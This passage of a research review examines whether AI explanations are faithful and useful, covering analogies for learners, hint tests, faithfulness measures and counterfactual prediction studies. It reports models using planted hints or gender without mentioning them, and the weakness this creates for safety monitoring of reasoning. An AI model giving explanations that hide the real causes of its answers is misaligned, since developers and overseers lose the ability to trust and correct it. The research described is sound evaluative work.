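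Students who knew the hobby used in an analogy well noticed flaws that others would have missed. A Sudoku puzzle works fairly well as an analogy for recursion because each filled cell leaves a smaller puzzle, until none is left. With some other interests, nothing guaranteed that the task would keep shrinking and eventually end, as recursion requires, and noticing this takes knowledge of both the hobby and recursion. All ten students had already completed a course that covered these concepts, so the study does not show how well the analogies teach beginners. It also compared analogies on a personal theme with technical explanations that had no such theme, so the students' preference could be due to the analogy or the theme.

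*LLM-Generated Personalized Analogies to Foster AI Literacy in Adult Novices* tested beginners before and after teaching and reports significant gains in comprehension and retention. These gains show that people learned something, but not that the analogies were the reason. The learners also wanted more examples and a better balance between analogies and technical detail.

### Explaining the subject or the answer

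A pupil learning about antibodies has little reason to care how a model reached its answer. But someone deciding whether to trust a model's prediction about a skin lesion may need to know what the prediction was based on, and even a good analogy may not reveal that.

In the skin-lesion experiment, the AI multiplied a score for each feature by a weight to get that feature's contribution to the prediction. The researchers called the evidence strong if the size of the contribution was at least 0.5 and moderate if it was between 0.1 and 0.5. The phrase "definitely a sign" therefore reflected the AI's calculation, but the beak came from a list of analogies written by crowdworkers and could at most help a reader grasp how strong the evidence was.

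When examples don't explain how an AI reached its decision, readers may fill in the process themselves. In *EUCA (2021)*, a study of explanations for people without technical training, participants saw cases similar to the one the AI had judged. One participant said the examples gave little detail about how the AI decided. Participants still compared the cases and formed their own idea of the process, and one called the examples "like a proof for my final decision".

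As He and colleagues warn, an analogy can't make an unfaithful explanation faithful. Suppose an AI calls a lesion malignant because of a ruler in the photograph, but its explanation cites the lesion's streaks. Comparing the streaks to a bird's beak would give the reader a clearer idea of a reason the AI never used, and might make her more likely to believe the explanation.

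## Developers using a model's explanations to predict and debug it

Suppose an AI classifies a lesion as malignant because there is a ruler in the photograph. The classification may be correct, but relying on the ruler could cause errors on other lesions, so the developer needs to know about it. If the explanation mentions only the lesion's streaks, the developer will expect the AI to rely on streaks in future, and may waste time improving how it detects them.

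For a developer, the worst fault in an explanation is leaving out a cause that affects the answer. A pupil can do without minor causes, but a developer wants to know about anything that could change the model's behaviour, even if it is irrelevant to the subject. Developers can also do more than most readers to check an explanation, because they can alter the input, run the model again and see whether it behaves as the explanation implies.

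### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation omits a cause by introducing one themselves. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the explanation mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues took this approach in their 2023 experiments with biased prompts. A developer reading only the models' explanations would not have learned of the biases.

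In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reports that these models too can use a hint without mentioning it.

How often models seem to omit a hint depends partly on what researchers count as a mention. A chain of thought might repeat the hint without stating that it affected the answer, and researchers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves hint tests out of its comparison of faithfulness measures because their results are sensitive to this judgement.

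Hint tests also become less informative as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to examine. But a model that ignores planted hints may still leave other causes of its answers out of its explanations. The paper quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledges that it has no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning is faithful. The lack of such a test is also a problem for safety methods that rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour.

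A developer can't assume that explanations found faithful on one task will be faithful on another. Andreas Madsen, Sarath Chandar and Siva Reddy concluded in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the dataset. They studied restricted kinds of explanation that they could check against the model's behaviour. They saw no reason to trust free-form explanations more than these, since free-form explanations can't be checked this way.

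### Whether measures of faithfulness agree

Other measures test whether the steps a model writes affect its answer. Sun and colleagues compared six of these measures in a study that is also a chapter of Sun's thesis.

| Measure | What researchers do | What they expect if the reasoning is faithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short | The original answer becomes less probable |
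| Adding a mistake | Put an error in one step and let the model continue | The original answer becomes less probable |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols | The original answer becomes less probable |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| CC-SHAP | Estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the reasoning | The same words matter for both |
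| Unlearning | Make the model forget the knowledge behind one step | The answer changes |

For example, suppose the model gives its original answer a probability of 0.9, and this falls to 0.3 when researchers cut the reasoning short. The score is 0.6, which suggests that the answer depended on the missing steps. If the probability stays at 0.9, the answer probably didn't depend on them. For unlearning, the score is the share of steps that change the answer when the model unlearns them, so two steps out of five would give a score of 0.4.

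Sun and colleagues tested whether the measures reward the same quality by using each one except CC-SHAP to train three small open models. Each model wrote several chains of thought for a question, and the researchers trained it to write more like the one that scored highest on the chosen measure. They then checked whether the model's scores on the other measures also rose.

Training on one of the first four measures raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%). Training on unlearning raised scores on the other five measures in 47 of 55 cases (85%). Sun and colleagues conclude that the two approaches are related, but that unlearning is the more reliable target for training. These counts give little support for that preference, because the two rates are close and the second leaves out one of the training runs.

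The size of the gains is better evidence. On science questions, training with filler raised the unlearning score about 83% as much as direct training did, while training with added mistakes raised it only about 21% as much. However, even direct training raised the score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The first four measures were also inconsistent with one another. Training on one of them raised the score on another in 96 of 144 cases, or two thirds, compared with about half expected from random changes. Sun and colleagues found that gains didn't reliably carry over between the measure that adds a mistake to the reasoning and the one that paraphrases it. This may be because a model that reacts strongly to any change in its written reasoning will do well when the change is an error and badly when it is only a rewording.

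A better score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning has become more faithful in general. Most of these measures also can't detect the omissions that matter most to developers. Corrupting or unlearning a step can show that the step affects the model's answer, but not that the model left something out. For example, every step about a lesion's streaks could affect the answer even if the model also relied on a ruler it didn't mention. CC-SHAP might detect some omissions, because it can reveal input words that affect the answer much more than they affect the reasoning.

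### Predicting the model's answers to altered inputs

Counterfactual simulatability tests whether an explanation lets a reader predict what the model will do next. In the version that Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a person reads a question with the model's answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answers to altered questions, skipping any for which the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. The researchers then run the model on the altered questions and compare its answers with the predictions.

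Developers judge an explanation by its precision and its generality. Precision is how often the predictions they make from the explanation match the model's answers. Generality is how wide a range of other inputs they can use it to predict the model's answers for.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant earns less than £20,000. A developer tests this explanation on ten altered applications.

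| Altered applications | Developer's prediction | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four with incomes still below £20,000 | Reject | Rejects all four |
| Four with higher incomes | Approve | Approves two and rejects two |
| Two with no income stated | None | Not counted |

The developer got six of eight predictions right, a precision of 75%. The two wrong predictions are the most useful. If the applicants in both live in the same neighbourhood as the original applicant, the developer can change only the neighbourhood and see whether the model's answer changes.

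Suppose the model's explanation had instead been that it rejects people who earn exactly £18,250, owe £9,100 and have worked in the same shop for 11 months. The developer could predict its answers only for applicants almost identical to the first. Those predictions might all be right, giving a precision of 100%, but the explanation would have little generality, so it would not help with the next thousand applications.

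The altered inputs have to be chosen carefully. Mayne and colleagues describe a case in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader needs to know the weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't give, so a wrong prediction would be weak evidence about the explanation's quality.

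### Explanations that improve predictions

A developer may also predict a model's answers well without an explanation, for instance by assuming that it will give the same answer to a similar question. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much the explanation adds:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the normalised gain is 30%.

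The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics included heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In six of the seven datasets, the altered questions were other cases from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Five models, including some of the 18, made the predictions.

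Explanations from every model raised average prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%). The benefit varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes, which supports the earlier warning about relying on results from another task.

About 15% of the smallest model's explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models were wrong after reading them, compared with 6% to 9% for the stronger models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. GPT-5.2's explanation didn't mention gender, even though gender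 affected its choice.

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with two possible answers. Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues extended the approach to generation tasks in 2025, but Mayne and colleagues still consider free-text generation an open problem for their own measure. Two summaries of the same report can differ in many ways, so a developer would first have to decide which differences matter.

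### Self-knowledge and good guesses

An explanation can help with predictions without describing how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. Explanations by the original model gave normalised gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the family, and those by other models gave 28.0% to 33.2%.

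The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage seems real, because the original models' explanations did better in every family, but it was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the improvement seems to come from a sensible account of why a model might give that answer, which another model can supply. An outside model would have more trouble guessing an odd cause, such as a ruler in a photograph, so developers most need the model's own explanation to be faithful in such cases.

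People also seem to gain less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Seeing the questions a second time may explain some of the extra confidence, but the increase is still far out of proportion to the gain in accuracy.

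When language models made the predictions in the same study, explanations raised their accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one. The models could decline to guess, so some of this gain may have come from guessing more often when they had an explanation.

People predicted the model's answers best when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. In other cases, a convincing detail misled them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The researchers cite this as an explanation that is persuasive but doesn't help predict the model's answer.

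These results are compatible with the positive case made by Mayne and colleagues, who tested newer models and had models instead of people make the predictions. Explanations contain information about what a model will do, but people may have trouble using it. Developers might do better than the volunteers, though neither study tested them. Until someone does, comparing their written predictions with the model's answers is safer for developers than relying on a feeling of having understood the model.

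### Debugging with a flawed explanation

An incomplete or unfaithful explanation can still give a developer something to test. GPT-5.2's supposed principle of inaction was specific enough for a single swap to disprove. No test could have contradicted a vaguer explanation, such as that the model had weighed all the relevant factors. The worked steps in the fraction example were useful because they too were specific enough to test.

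Herrewijnen and colleagues list debugging and auditing among the uses of explanations when models make decisions with little human oversight. They advise readers to evaluate explanations as arguments rather than treat them as records of the model's reasoning. They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A developer can respect both points by using an explanation of doubtful faithfulness to choose a test, and then acting on the result of the test.

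Their paper reports no experiment, but it gives good reasons to repeat such tests. A model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. Asking for an explanation may also affect the decision. If the loan model changes its answer when the developer changes the neighbourhood, the developer should run both versions several times before concluding that the neighbourhood caused the change.

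Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this randomness limits predictions. Even someone who always predicted the most likely answer from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The gain from its explanations was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for some but not most of the shortfall.

A developer with thousands of explanations to read may want another model to look for faulty steps. This is risky because the second model may follow the faulty reasoning to the same wrong answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) replaced models' reasoning with reasoning written by other models, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On medical calculations, this raised the rate at which models gave the same answer from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of the shared answers were wrong.

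Weak reasoning could also mislead a better model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was right 45% of the time with no reasoning, but only 26% when given reasoning from OpenThinker-7B, a smaller and less accurate model. The researchers hadn't asked the models to look for errors, so a checker told to do that might do better. A developer could also have the checker solve the problem before it sees the explanation.

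### Patterns across many explanations

A fault that recurs across explanations gives a developer a better idea of where to look than a single faulty explanation, which may be an accident. Mayne and colleagues looked for recurring faults by comparing how often explanations were highly misleading when a given feature changed and when it didn't. For example, if 12% of explanations are highly misleading when education changes and 8% when it stays the same, the relative risk is 12/8, or 1.5.

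On the income questions, a person's education level had a relative risk of about 1.4 in the paper's text and 1.6 in its chart. Sex, race and age were all close to 1. The researchers conclude that most misleading explanations reflect the difficulty of describing how a model uses relevant information, rather than an attempt to hide social bias.

A relative risk of 1 for sex means that explanations were no more likely to mislead when sex changed. Sex could still have affected the answers, so this doesn't show that the models were unbiased. The dilemma with the four men and four women also shows that an average can hide individual cases in which a model's explanation leaves out a social bias.

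Recurring gaps in a model's explanations are easier to find than their source. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that developers could trace these gaps to the training data, which is plausible but untested. ELIA, an interactive website from Eidt and Feldhus's *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), could help. It searches the training data of the open model OLMo for documents similar to the user's prompt. Similar documents are a reasonable place to start, but similarity doesn't prove that a document influenced the answer. Retraining the model without the suspect documents and checking whether the fault disappears would give stronger evidence.

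### Whether knowing about AI makes readers more critical

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) compared how people with and without AI expertise judge explanations. The nine experts were AI researchers and people who work on explainable AI, not specialists in the subjects of the questions. The other 11 participants were laypeople whom Feustel and colleagues knew personally.

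Participants read conversations about a machine-learning system that assessed loan applications or the risk of diabetes. For each conversation, they rated two explanations of the system's prediction, one from a fixed template and one that an OpenAI model wrote from the same information. The paper calls this model GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.

| Average rating (1–5) | AI experts, template | AI experts, OpenAI model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, OpenAI model |
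| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness for feature importance only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts rated the OpenAI model's explanations as less correct than the templates, but laypeople didn't. The gap was largest for explanations of how much each feature had contributed to a prediction. The researchers had reversed the direction of a chart to make it easier for laypeople. The model was given a description of the reversed chart, but sometimes interpreted the bars as if they still had their usual direction.

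Feustel and colleagues report that laypeople rated the model's explanations as more correct, but not significantly so (p = 0.42). For feature importance, laypeople also rated the templates higher, again not significantly. Participants in each group hardly agreed with one another about correctness, even when the researchers counted only the three most consistent raters. The study is therefore only weak evidence that knowing about AI helps people spot errors.

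The results are clearer on what experts liked. They rated the OpenAI model's explanations as less correct than the templates but much more useful. A developer who notices mistakes in a fluent explanation may still prefer it, much as the doctors in the X-ray experiment preferred text to heat maps.

Developers can also study a model's internal workings without asking it to explain itself. The results are usually hard to read, so ELIA has a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describe them in plain language. ELIA covers three kinds of analysis: which input words influenced the output, what kind of task the model's internal state resembles, and which internal features led to the answer.

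Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science students, who answered three multiple-choice questions about each analysis. Average scores were 95% for students with the least experience of language models, 98% for those with some experience, and 100% for those the researchers called experts. Experience did not correlate significantly with score (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23), and the researchers suggest that the explanations helped inexperienced students catch up.

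That may be true, but the study can't show it. Almost everyone got nearly every question right, which left little room for experience to make a difference, and 18 people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. No group used ELIA without the written explanations. The "experts" were undergraduates, not people who build language models.

The written explanations contained errors, even though they described measurements instead of relying on a model's account of itself. Eidt and Feldhus checked individual claims against the underlying data, using a program and, for some claims, the same model that had written them. About 96% of the claims about internal features passed, compared with 89% of those about the influence of input words. A developer who acts on such a description still has to check it against the measurements. The students may have needed more than the written explanations,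 since they often relied on the person running the study to explain what they were looking at.
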